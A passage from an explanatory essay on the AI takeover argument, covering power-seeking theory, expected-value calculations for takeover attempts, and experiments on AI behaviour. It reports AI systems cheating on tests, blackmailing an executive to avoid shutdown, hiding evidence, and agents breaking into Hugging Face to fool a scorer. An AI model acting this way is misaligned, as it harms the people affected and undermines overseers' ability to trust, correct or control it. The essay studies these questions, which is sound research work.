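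Punishment can deter a system that has something to lose. In the starting example, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −0.5 raises the chance of success the system needs from 0.6 to about 0.73. But it is hard to threaten a paperclip maker with anything worse than making no more paperclips, unless the threat includes destroying the ones it has made.

### Modest goals and dislikes

A system with a modest goal has little to gain from a takeover. Carlsmith discusses a variant of Bostrom's 32-paperclip case in which the system wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure. If it is already 99.9% sure that it has made one, coexistence has an expected value of 0.999 for it. If a failed takeover would lead people to destroy the paperclip, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. A modest goal therefore offers good protection against a system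 that might fail, but much less against one that is sure to succeed and would give up almost nothing by taking over.

Goals with a deadline can also prevent a takeover. A system that only cares about delivering a cup of coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a week. Carlsmith suggests many useful AI systems will care about longer periods, since people will want them to do things like run a company for a year. He sees the classic arguments' assumption that these systems will care about the entire future of the universe as a weak point.

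Developers might also train a system to dislike some of the actions a takeover would require. In the last row of the table of situations, lying and violence lower the value of the outcome to the system by 0.3 whether the takeover succeeds or fails, so it needs a 90% chance of success. A very capable system might avoid this penalty by finding a plan that doesn't count as lying or violence by its own understanding of those words. Carlsmith thinks such a plan is harder to find if there are only a few routes to takeover, because developers can then try to train the system against each one.

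### Thorstad on how much power a system would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence establish something much weaker than the takeover argument needs. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
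- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His uses for money do not show how far he would go to get it. Similarly, an AI could have many uses for power and still not want to control the world.

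One informal defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will probably build misaligned systems by accident. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. He thinks nobody has shown that errors in training are likely to cause such severe misalignment.

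As evidence, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence against the idea that a capable AI must interpret a careless instruction literally. Like GPT-4's apparent respect for moral limits, it is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power.

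Thorstad also examines a mathematical defence by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, a robot can switch itself off, or it can stay on and go to either the left room or the right room. Each goal ranks these three outcomes, and there are six possible rankings. Switching off comes first in two of them and one of the rooms comes first in the other four, so staying on is best for twice as many goals as switching off.

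Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues give little argument for the step from staying switched on to disempowering humanity. A robot might want to stay on to help people or to save the whales.

He then imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move between but never leave. If Dreamland adds ten outcomes to the two rooms and each of the 12 is equally likely to be the best, there is a 10 in 12 chance that Dreamland contains the best one. If counting goals were a reliable guide to behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by building a big enough Dreamland. If a sophisticated robot would treat Dreamland as just another way of being switched off, we can't infer much about its goals from the number of outcomes.

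Thorstad's most important objection is that people do not get their goals by shuffling values at random. Suppose he gives helping an old woman across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping these numbers would turn him into a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. An AI's goals likewise depend on how it learns and what it learns from. This undermines any attempt to predict the behaviour of real systems directly from Turner's theorem. But neither the theorem nor the objection shows whether training will produce good goals.

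### How defenders reply

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to similar criticisms in an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney treats an agent as powerful if it can bring about a wide range of probabilities for different outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are completely unknown, so that it is as likely to prefer one outcome as any other. If one option lets the agent do everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra power makes the agent better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are, it is almost certain to choose the first.

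In real life, though, most choices involve gaining one kind of power and losing another. In a four-outcome version of one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes will take the first option, because it can then be certain of an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So nobody can say which option a completely unknown agent is more likely to choose.

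This problem mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney argues that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they already had very good prospects without it or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence might predict very little. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. But he does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, so his result does not give the probability that such an agent would seek power.

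A similar dispute took place in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss four ways humanity might survive the development of AI: technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban the research, the AIs' goals could prevent them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They cite instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that AIs will have safe goals. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that convergence doesn't show how much power an AI would seek. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always better for him. Svarc argues that, to support their conclusion, Cappelen and colleagues would need to show that, for many plausible goals, seeking power would be an AI's best choice overall even if it destroyed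 humanity. He notes that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept this point but say they meant only that convergence makes safe goals somewhat less likely. They add that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, whereas people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also suggest that convergence would be more dangerous if people treated AIs badly, for example by constantly deleting them, taking the products of their work and frustrating their goals.

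Svarc and Thorstad are right that the usefulness of power does not show that most intelligent systems would try to control the world. According to the replies, an attempt becomes much more likely when a system has little to lose by attacking, would gain a great deal from total control, and expects to win. Such an AI would have a good reason to try. How common these AIs will be depends on their training and on how people treat them.

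Other AIs could also affect the decision, because they might resist a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world dominated by one superintelligent AI with a world that contains many. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of being on humanity's side. If there is only one, people have a 50% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, the friendly half might secure about half of the world's resources, and people would survive. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might find it easy to kill everyone anyway, and the friendly ones might be less capable.

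### What a successful takeover would be evidence of

If an AI took over, people might conclude that it must have been extremely effective. The takeover would be strong evidence of this only if a much less effective system would have been unlikely to succeed.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds in which an AI tries to take over. In 500 of them the AI is highly effective, and in the other 500 it is a poor planner. Suppose people resist as hard as they can, so that a highly effective AI succeeds 40% of the time and a poor planner only 2% of the time. Effective AIs then succeed in 200 worlds and poor planners in 10. Someone who learned only that a takeover had succeeded should be about 95% confident (200/210) that the AI was highly effective.

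Now suppose that people had already put AIs in charge of power grids, banks and armed forces. Almost any AI in that position might be able to take control, so the probability of success might be 0.5 for a highly effective AI and 0.4 for a poor planner. With 500 AIs of each kind, 250 effective AIs and 200 poor planners would succeed, and 250/450 is about 0.56. A successful takeover would raise the probability that the AI was highly effective only from 50% to about 56%, although it might be just as disastrous.

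These calculations assume that both kinds of AI are equally likely to attempt a takeover, but an effective AI might be better at recognising a bad bet. If it has a 0.4 chance of success and coexistence is worth 0.6 to it, it should not try. Suppose that, in the world where people resist, effective AIs try only a tenth as often as poor planners. Of 500 effective AIs, 50 would then try and 20 would succeed, compared with 10 successes among 500 poor planners. The probability that a successful AI was highly effective falls from 95% to about 67%. Some takeovers would therefore succeed by luck, even though attempting them was a bad decision.

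The number of attempts matters too. If 100 poor planners try independently, each with a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. People who saw only the winner could easily mistake it for a brilliant strategist.

### Losing control without a mastermind

People could also lose control without any AI deciding to take it. In their reply to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues discuss her distinction between decisive risks, which arrive all at once like a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up slowly. They accept that relatively weak AIs could cause human extinction over hundreds of years, and note that AI becomes harder to remove as it spreads through the economy. Such a slow loss of control is often called gradual disempowerment.

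A supermarket might let an AI order its food because rival chains already do, and a ministry might use one to decide benefit claims because it costs less than paying staff. Each decision could be sensible for whoever makes it. But after several decades, it might be impossible to switch the systems off without stopping food deliveries and payments to millions of people. Officials might then have little choice but to accept the systems' recommendations. This could happen without any single AI planning it or being especially good at achieving goals.

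This would be an AI takeover only if it happened against human wishes. People might agree to every step without wanting the result. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* was mainly concerned with violent or unlawful takeovers, and said his argument about drawbacks and benefits did not apply to a peaceful one in which people voluntarily hand over control. Another replied that a takeover could be lawful without being voluntary. In the second commenter's deliberately extreme example, AIs get politicians to legalise the heat pollution from robot factories, which then spread across the ocean floor until the oceans boil.

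A gradual loss of control would be weak evidence of effectiveness, because it could happen with many mediocre systems as well as brilliant ones. It would not be evidence of human-like judgement, since the systems would only need to do their jobs well enough for people to keep relying on them.

Tarsney gives an extreme example of power that rests on other people's cooperation. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, but none of them needed to be clever to get it. Similarly, a simple control program could have complete power over a country's electricity if engineers had connected it to every power station and removed all the manual switches. A programming error could then make it cut off the whole country, and nobody would be able to stop it.

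## What experiments on AI systems show about effectiveness without judgement

How capable an AI model appears can depend on whether its examiners count cheating as success. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. It found that the model could do software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An examiner who cares only about passing scores would use the higher figure, while one who expects a model to do what the task's designers plainly wanted would use the lower one.

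Critics of the takeover argument often assume that a very capable system would understand that it shouldn't do something its makers would hate, and that it therefore wouldn't do it. Experiments on language models can test these two assumptions separately, but only in systems much less capable than a superintelligence.

### The time-horizon measure

METR tests a model on more than 100 software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, these take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. If a model nearly always finished ten-minute tasks, finished half of the four-hour tasks and rarely finished anything longer, its time horizon would be about four hours. The model might need only 20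 minutes for a four-hour task.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
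|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails the other three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the examiners leave out the five cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last method would put its time horizon above 40 hours.

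METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR thinks the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

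Neither the highest nor the lowest figure is a pure measure of ability. The lowest counts cheating as failure, even when the model could have solved the task honestly. The highest counts cheating as success, so it would carry over to real work only if the model found similar loopholes there. Exploiting a bug in a test can earn a passing score, but it doesn't give a customer a working program.

### Whether models know that they are cheating

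AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Older systems often did this without any understanding of what people wanted. In a well-known case, an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it couldn't have known that the aim was to finish.

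METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that could recognise what they were doing. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

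o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the higher rate may be partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. These figures may be underestimates, because METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

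METR also tried telling o3 more clearly what it wanted. It added one of four instructions to a research task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

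People who did METR's tasks earned more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

On many tasks, o3 could describe what the user wanted and recognise that it had done something else. This supports the claim that a capable system would know when its actions differ from what people want. But the cheating continued even after METR spelled out what it wanted, which is evidence against the claim that such knowledge is enough to make a system act better.

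There are other ways to interpret o3's answers. A model that answers correctly when asked about its behaviour afterwards may not have considered the question while it was working. On some tasks, o3 consistently answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention. METR also suggests that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. In that case, a model that looks for loopholes in tests would not necessarily look for them in real work.

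Cheating also did not consistently increase or decrease as models became more capable. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, some of which adapted earlier tests by METR and another research group, Palisade. o3 again cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Among Anthropic's Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than the older 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer and more capable Opus 4 cheated less than 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models compared, also judged what counted as cheating, so small differences may not mean much.

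### Moral advice and moral conduct

Language models have become good at giving moral advice. In 2025, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is a demanding comparison, since few people could write advice that readers would prefer to a professional philosopher's.

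The ratings measure what readers thought of the advice, and readers may prefer an answer because it is clear or tactful rather than right. The model was also advising on other people's problems, in which it had no part. Dung's amoralist, who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it, would do well in the same study. The result is good evidence that a model can produce judgements that sensible people respect, but it does not show how the model would behave if it had something to gain by ignoring those judgements.

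Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the threat. Anthropic later summarised other scenarios as involving corporate espionage and murder.

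The models worked out why the executive would give in and described what was wrong with threatening him. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can recognise an act as wrong and still do it.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately removed most of the harmless options and placed the damaging secret where the model would find it. They also said that they had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. Some models wrote that the situation might be a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Since blackmail was less common when the model wrote that it was in a test, the results suggest that the artificial setting does not fully explain the high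 rates. But what a model writes about being tested may not match what determines its behaviour.

heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks on this evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmails anyone. Anthropic has published such results in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model and what it found. The company blamed the earlier models' blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If that is right, the models had learned the behaviour from people's stories and did not have to work out for themselves that survival was useful.

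Full marks on a test may only show that a model has learned how to behave in that kind of test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The blackmail result alone would have made Sonnet 4.5's judgement seem better than it was.

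Anthropic got a more encouraging result from training on "difficult advice", examples in which the AI gives advice rather than having to act in an ethical dilemma itself, as it does in the blackmail test. This training improved results on the test as much as training on similar dilemmas did, with about a 28th as much data. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The experiment suggests that training a model to give good advice can also improve its conduct.

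Anthropic reduced its models' tendency to resort to blackmail within a few generations. This is some of the best evidence for people who expect judgement to accompany capability, because proponents of the takeover argument often assume that a system's goals will be hard to correct. However, the improvement came after Anthropic deliberately changed its training. Capability had not been enough to prevent the behaviour, since Claude Opus 4 was one of the most capable models of its time and among the most likely to resort to blackmail.

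Anthropic has also found new faults in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. The researchers searched many situations for harmful behaviour, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

A low rate of misbehaviour could mean that a model has good values or that it detects when it is being watched. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had seen it try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these fairly obvious faults and told METR about them. METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

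### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents wrote while they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations.

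Each agent was supposed to work alone and use only one specified weakness. But the test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

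The agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score their work. They had discovered within hours how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared computers or login details, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30%.

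Many agents knew that the attack was not part of their task. One wrote that breaking into outside systems went beyond what it was supposed to do, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. But a scan of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

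The agents took some interests besides their own into account. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Weighing several interests is one component of human-like judgement, and these agents did so in a limited way, giving far more weight to one another's test scores than to the interests of the company whose computers they were breaking into. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain part of this behaviour.

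The agents were also wrong to think that OpenAI's scorer read the records of their work, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. As in Legg and Hutter's game with the gunman, an agent's choice should be judged by what it had reason to expect, and the agents had based their belief on a published paper about the test. Even so, Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined it in the broad hope of finding something interesting. Their technical skill was impressive, but they often planned poorly even for the goal they had.

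The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught some of the agents' mistakes and expected that there were more. They did not check the classification of motives in detail, and they looked at only 10 to 30 records when they tested whether the agents under investigation knew that their behaviour was unintended. The records also came mainly from agents that had used the message board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined the attack, but this is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of other agents that OpenAI launched.

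The incident is evidence that a system capable of a complicated attack may carry it out for a trivial reason. It happened outside the laboratory, to a real company. It also fits part of the instrumental convergence thesis, since agents with different tasks all sought information and access to computers. But they sought these things to get a test score, and nothing in the report suggests that they sought lasting control over people. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge.

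### Consistent preferences

A takeover in pursuit of paperclips would require a system that kept the same goal for a long time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have stable preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They swapped the order of the two options to make sure a model wasn't just choosing whichever came first.

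The researchers then looked for cycles, such as a model preferring a parrot to a piano, a piano to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices do. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

To describe a model's preferences, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

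P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ (phi) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the piano has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the number in brackets is about 1.41, and the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time. A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also treated some situations as valuable for what they could lead to.

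Some of the preferences look like better judgement, and others like worse. Larger models ranked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion lower than smaller models did, with exceptions. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. Larger models were also less willing to accept large changes to their values, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would predict.

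These experiments undermine the idea that a language model has no preferences and only repeats whatever the latest prompt suggests. But a model can prefer one sentence to another without having a plan. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. More capable models had more consistent preferences, but a model's values can be consistent whether they are good or terrible.

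### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. To separate the two, they divided a model's error into bias, which is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which is the part that changes:

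error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The dam controller can illustrate it. Suppose that it should keep the water at 50 metres, and that three versions of it each run twice:

| Water levels in two runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 and 54 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 46 and 54 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
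| 50 and 54 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Either controller could flood a town, but only the one that reaches 54 metres both times looks like a system with a misaligned goal, because it behaves as if it had the wrong target. The other reaches 46 metres and then 54, so it is right on average but unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Even then, the longer attempts were more erratic, although they were about as accurate.

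Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

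Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This weakens the case for expecting a paperclip maker, which would have to follow one goal through years of difficult work. But it does not support the idea that capable systems have good judgement. An agent that answers differently each time it is asked whether it would accept being switched off has not reached a wise decision through careful thought.

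A rising share of variance also doesn't mean a model is becoming less reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, of which 30 is variance, and a larger one has a total error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 30% to 80%, even though the larger model is more accurate and less erratic. If its remaining errors were rare enough, it could still carry out long plans.

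The choice of tasks matters even more. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, and they believe their models had not learned from badly chosen rewards. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. METR's research tasks may be an example, since o3 cheated on one of them in every run. If training had taught a model to cheat, better training would make it cheat more reliably, as it would with anything else the model had been taught to do.

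The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured which outcomes a model prefers when it chooses between short descriptions, while Hägele and colleagues measured how consistently it performs when a task takes many steps. A model with stable preferences might fail to act on them consistently during a long task, just as a person can have firm preferences about how to spend the day and still waste most of it. This would make a takeover by a single agent harder.

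Error correction could change this. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model divided the variance by about the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. They point out that this is often impractical in the real world, because an agent can't undo an action and try again. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face reproduced one another's results and sometimes stopped one another's plans. They also wasted effort, gave contradictory orders and ruined some of their own runs, but Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved results no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran. Assessing one agent's consistency could therefore underestimate what a large group of agents can do.

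## Whether the disagreement is only about the word

Someone trying to contain agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face needs to know what the agents can do, what they are trying to achieve and which computers they can reach. Deciding whether they count as intelligent would not help. If the same is true of a takeover, people who argue about whether a paperclip maker could be intelligent may be disagreeing only about the word "intelligent".

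In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) offers a way to check whether a disagreement is only about a word. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if this means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment have nothing left to disagree about except how to use "go round".

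Most disputes are harder to diagnose, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word. The two sides then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. If each side has its own definition, they can replace the word with two new ones. For example, people arguing about free will might use "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They may then find that they agree about how much moral responsibility each kind of freedom allows.

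### What is left of the three objections

Let "intelligence₁" mean instrumental effectiveness, and let "intelligence₂" mean human-like judgement, including a readiness to give up trivial or cruel goals. Critics who say that the paperclip maker failed to reflect on its goal mean that it lacks intelligence₂, and Bostrom can agree. They may still disagree about whether a system could acquire enough intelligence₁ to overpower humanity without acquiring intelligence₂ in the process, a question that neither definition settles.

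Less remains of the objection that the system must have misunderstood its instructions. Pinker and Russell already agreed that a very powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, whatever they called it. They still disagreed about whether competent engineers would build such a system and put it in charge of anything important.

The objection that a takeover would be a bad plan is just as strong without the word "intelligence". Both sides mean the same thing by a good plan, but they disagree about the odds and payoffs of a takeover.

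Banning the word can also expose a false agreement. Mitchell and Bostrom could both accept that a superintelligence would have common sense. But they would agree on very little if one meant that it would know what a flood does to a town, and the other meant that it would therefore refuse to cause one.

Several questions remain, and they call for different kinds of answer:

| Remaining question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
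|---|---|---|
| Does training a system to be capable also give it goals that people can live with? | Fact | Comparing how more and less capable systems behave in situations far from their training |
| Would developers notice a harmful goal in time? | Fact | Planting such a goal in a test system and seeing whether other researchers find it |
| Would a takeover serve the system's goal better than coexistence? | Fact | Estimating its chance of success and how much it needs people |
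| Is it contrary to reason to pursue paperclips at any cost? | Value | Philosophical argument |
| How much risk of a takeover is worth accepting for the benefits of AI? | Value | Political debate, informed by the answers to the questions of fact |

The question about reason shows a limit of the test. Chalmers imagines two philosophers who agree on every other fact about an action but disagree about whether it is right. If he bans the word "right", they can still argue about whether people ought to do it. If he also bans "ought", they soon run out of words to express their disagreement. He thinks they may then have reached "bedrock", a dispute that is real rather than verbal, about a concept so basic that nobody can explain it in simpler terms. Followers of Hume and Kant might likewise agree about everything the paperclip maker will do and still disagree about whether its goal is contrary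 to reason.

If people agree on everything else but still dispute which of the two notions is *really* intelligence, Chalmers thinks their dispute is only about how the word is used, which a survey of English speakers could settle.

Dismissing the whole dispute as verbal would be unfair, though. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that this charge carries a heavy burden of proof when philosophers have argued carefully, because it implies that their debate was pointless. Mitchell's central claim, stated without the word "intelligence", is that no system could handle the full range of problems that people handle unless it also had emotions, values and a sense of self. That is a substantive claim about what anyone can build, and it could turn out to be false.

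### The takeover argument without the word

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version of the takeover argument that hardly uses the word "intelligence". When he does use it, he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he says that he does not mean the ability to achieve objectives. A footnote invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list of abilities. The argument itself concerns systems with three properties:

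- Advanced capability. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans.

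AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it may have no objective that the plan serves.

He then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
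|---|---|
| People will be able to build systems with all three properties at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
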